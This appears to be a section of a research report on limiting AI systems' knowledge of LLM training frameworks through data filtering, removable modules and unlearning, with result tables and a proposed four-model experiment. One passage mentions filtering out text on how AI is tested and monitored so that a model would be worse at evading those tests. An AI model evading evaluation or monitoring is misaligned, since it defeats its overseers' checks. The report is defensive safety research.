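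Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical knowledge. They measured the damage to neighbouring subjects by how much less likely a model was to give the correct answers. Their method filters out documents and also suppresses medical knowledge during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this method with unlearning, which changes a model after training. The table gives the increase in loss compared with an unfiltered model of 1.03 billion weights.

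| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (20% of tokens) | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

With either kind of filtering alone, biology lost about a third as much as medicine. In this comparison, token filtering removed more medical knowledge but was not clearly more selective. Suppression was more selective, with biology losing only about a seventh as much as medicine. MPI programming is arguably closer to training frameworks than biology is to medicine, so we should expect at least as much damage to it as to biology.

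Anthropic also checked whether filtering harmful information out of the training data damaged a model's coding ability. The model's score on a test of the harmful information fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would score 25%), with no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. But the filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so this was also a mild intervention.

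### Keeping a subject in removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that developers can later switch off. Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a network's units for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only those units, and the network processed text labelled as something else with those units switched off. Unlabelled text trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved units' weights to zero.

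The test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on the English Wikipedia. For the same level of other knowledge, the method removed more biology than filtering out biology articles did, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Training needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge. The method is also less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. In a smaller experiment that removed Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text still mainly changed the reserved units.

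*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small separate module to a model for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The main model had 800 million weights and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million on each subject. Developers can switch the modules on in any combination, so a laboratory could give its engineers a version with a training-framework module and run the science system without it. Filtered models would require a separate training run for each version.

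Roland and colleagues measure how much a model retains of a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With labels on only half of the data, their method reduced the removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering left them at 0.85. Roland and colleagues suspect that even 0.60 is far from zero because, in small models, much of the ability to predict any text comes from general language. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, removal was more thorough in larger models.

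*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design that stores knowledge of a subject in a "sink" that can be turned off. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the sink on, and about a city council meeting and an association of colleges with it off.

### Experiments on software and AI knowledge

Lisp is the closest of these subjects to a training framework. Roland and colleagues chose it to represent a niche or private code base, and removed a model's knowledge of it while keeping the model's knowledge of other programming languages. But Lisp looks very different from the languages scientists use, while training frameworks are written mostly in Python, C++ and CUDA, which many scientific codes also use. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible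 to separate them cleanly with any method.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) applies unlearning to outdated programming interfaces. This is closer in subject, but a model that forgets an interface may still know another way to do the task.

No published experiment appears to have removed knowledge of machine learning itself. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, so that a model would be worse at evading those tests. That text covers AI research, but not how to build training software.

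Anthropic limits Claude Fable 5's help with training frontier language models without removing the knowledge from the model. Since the company withdrew a hidden version of this limit (Goldman, 2026), such requests have gone openly to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A restriction on use is easier to correct than a filter on training data. Fable 5's safeguards at first sent the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, but Fable 5 soon answered it normally. A developer who had wrongly filtered out the CUDA guide would have to train the model further to restore that knowledge.

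### Which documents would have to go

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. Work on training frameworks involves some of this precise knowledge, such as the options of Megatron-LM. But the ability to find a rank that has left a collective operation comes from a much wider range of documents, many of them about simulations.

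The table shows how this distinction applies to the main kinds of document. It is this report's own analysis, based on the tasks in the earlier sections.

| Document | Decision | What it teaches about training | Scientific work lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI standard and tutorials | Keep | The collectives that training uses | Most simulations on more than one node |
| Slurm manual | Keep | How to launch and requeue jobs | Job scripts for large runs |
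| CUDA guide | Keep | Kernel tuning and tensor cores | Fast GPU code |
| Fortran and Kokkos models | Keep | Where to keep data, and how to check a new version | Ports of existing models |
| Textbooks on numerical optimisation | Keep | Gradient descent | Fitting parameters to measurements |
| NCCL guide | Contested | The library most frameworks call | Some fast exchanges between GPUs, though MPI can often do them |
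| JAX manual and climate code | Contested | Automatic differentiation | Gradients through land and ocean models |
| PyTorch manual | Contested | Complete training programs | Small learned substitutes for parts of a simulation |
| *AERIS* and *ORBIT* papers and code | Contested | Ways to split a large network, and learning-rate schedules | Large learned weather models |
| Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed code, manuals and bug reports | Remove | The frameworks themselves | Help with training large weather models |
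| Papers on training optimisers, batch size, scaling laws and reinforcement learning for language models | Remove | How to plan and tune a large training run | Some tuning of learned weather models |

If only the last two rows were removed, the oceanographer would lose almost nothing. But the system would still learn from the first five rows how to sum arrays across ranks, tune a kernel, restart a job and trace a hang, and building a training framework requires all of these skills.

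Removing the contested documents would also harm scientific work. The NCCL guide is the easiest to give up, since the MPI standard defines nearly the same operations. JAX is the hardest, because a scientist who wants the gradient of a land model needs the same functions as someone training a network. A token filter can't separate the two uses when they share a line of code. A laboratory might accept the loss if it only wanted conventional simulations, but not if it wanted a successor to AERIS.

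### Working out what is missing

A capable system might reconstruct some of the removed material. Suppose it has learned from the documents marked "keep", and a scientist asks it to fit a parameter θ to *n* measurements. It has to reduce the average error *J*, where *J*_i is the error for measurement *i*. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

dJ/dθ = (1/n) × (dJ_1/dθ + dJ_2/dθ + … + dJ_n/dθ)

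Each rank can add up the terms for its own measurements, and an all-reduce gives the total. This is data-parallel training if θ is replaced by the weights of a network and the measurements by training examples. The formula for tensor parallelism also follows from the rules for multiplying matrices in blocks. A system with knowledge of linear algebra and MPI would have the knowledge needed for both methods, but it would still have to think of combining the two subjects, as deep-learning developers did with the ring all-reduce.

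Knowledge specific to training large models, such as how to choose a data mixture, is harder to derive because it comes mainly from experiments, so filtering would work best on this knowledge. A system with access to a large cluster could still run the experiments itself, but that would take more time and computing power than reading a paper.

Experiments so far provide little evidence about this kind of reasoning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that models may combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes. Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept most of their biology knowledge and still scored near chance on medical exams, so they didn't reconstruct the missing medical knowledge. But medicine depends on many facts that nobody could derive from biology, and a model with 1.8 billion weights can't reason as well as current systems.

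Another problem is that a filter can miss short fragments about training. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents. Scientific material would also contain many fragments about training, such as the PyTorch example in a cluster manual. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they think this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

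It may also be hard to make a model narrow by limiting its training data. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, summarises work by Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and colleagues on why a model seems to need training on nearly everything to excel at one complex skill. If that holds for scientific computing, a filter broad enough to keep the model from reconstructing the removed knowledge could also make it worse at scientific work.

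### Looking it up

A system that can't work out a missing fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien's group wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A training framework's manual would probably help in the same way, because many of the failures in *CommBench* came from unfamiliar library functions, which a manual describes.

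Developers would also find it hard to keep manuals away from a useful assistant. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed are public, and computing centres often install PyTorch for their users. An agent like the one that ported FESOM2 could open PyTorch's source code on the machine where it works. Further training can also restore knowledge that developers have removed.

Circuit breaking is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that it made models worse at answering questions from a passage that contained the answer. Using it to remove knowledge of training frameworks might do too much damage to scientific computing. A page on NCCL's all-reduce closely resembles one on MPI's, so a model that couldn't use the first would probably have trouble with the second.

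For models that stay on the developer's own servers, O'Brien's group suggest keeping sensitive documents in a separate library that only trusted users can open. A science laboratory could instead give its system only a fixed set of approved manuals, on machines without internet access or a training framework. The protection would then come as much from controlling the machines as from filtering.

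A filtered system could also learn to decline questions about training. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions. After token removal, the models refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary requests more often. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A system that knew nothing about neural networks might therefore learn to refuse the whole subject, but not learn to refuse help with a language model while still helping with a small neural network that models clouds.

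### A direct test

Testing whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated would require four models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The first would train on all the data, the second would exclude documents marked "remove", and the third would also exclude the contested ones. The fourth would instead exclude an equal amount of unrelated code, to show how much losing any code lowers performance. The filters would have to cover every stage of training, including later practice on programming tasks, or the models could learn about frameworks there.

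The scientific half of the test would consist of Fortran routines to port, with saved inputs and outputs like those from CReSS, and MPI programs that hang. The other half would use the framework faults that Yu and colleagues collected. Before the test, people would separate the faults an HPC engineer would recognise from those that require knowledge of training. Each model would try every framework fault twice, first without the manual and then with it.

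| Scientific ports after filtering | Framework faults, no manual | Framework faults, with manual | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good | Much worse | Much worse | The two kinds of knowledge can be separated |
| As good | Much worse | As good | Filtering removed facts that the manual supplies |
| As good | As good | As good | The remaining documents teach the same skill |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Filtering removed something that both need |

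Small language models could not do these tasks. Rathi and Radford got no useful exam results from models below 1.8 billion parameters, so they compared how well those models predicted text. A first test that needs little compute could likewise compare how well small models predict framework code, MPI code and ocean-model code that the filter had left untouched.

The full test would need a model closer to Qwen3.8-27B, which solved most of the scientific GPU tasks in *HPCAgent-Bench*. By the 6*ND* rule, training a model with 27 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight would take about 9 × 10²² operations. On 500 A100 GPUs running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, that would take about 16 days per model, or 65 days for all four. The models might still be weaker than Qwen if Qwen was trained on more text. Roland's modules could reduce the computation, because a single training run with one module for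 the "remove" documents and another for the contested ones would replace the first three models.

The most likely result is a mixture of the second and third rows. A filtered model should still recognise a mismatched collective or a buffer overwritten too early, because scientific codes have the same faults. It would probably miss faulty loss scaling until someone gave it the manual.
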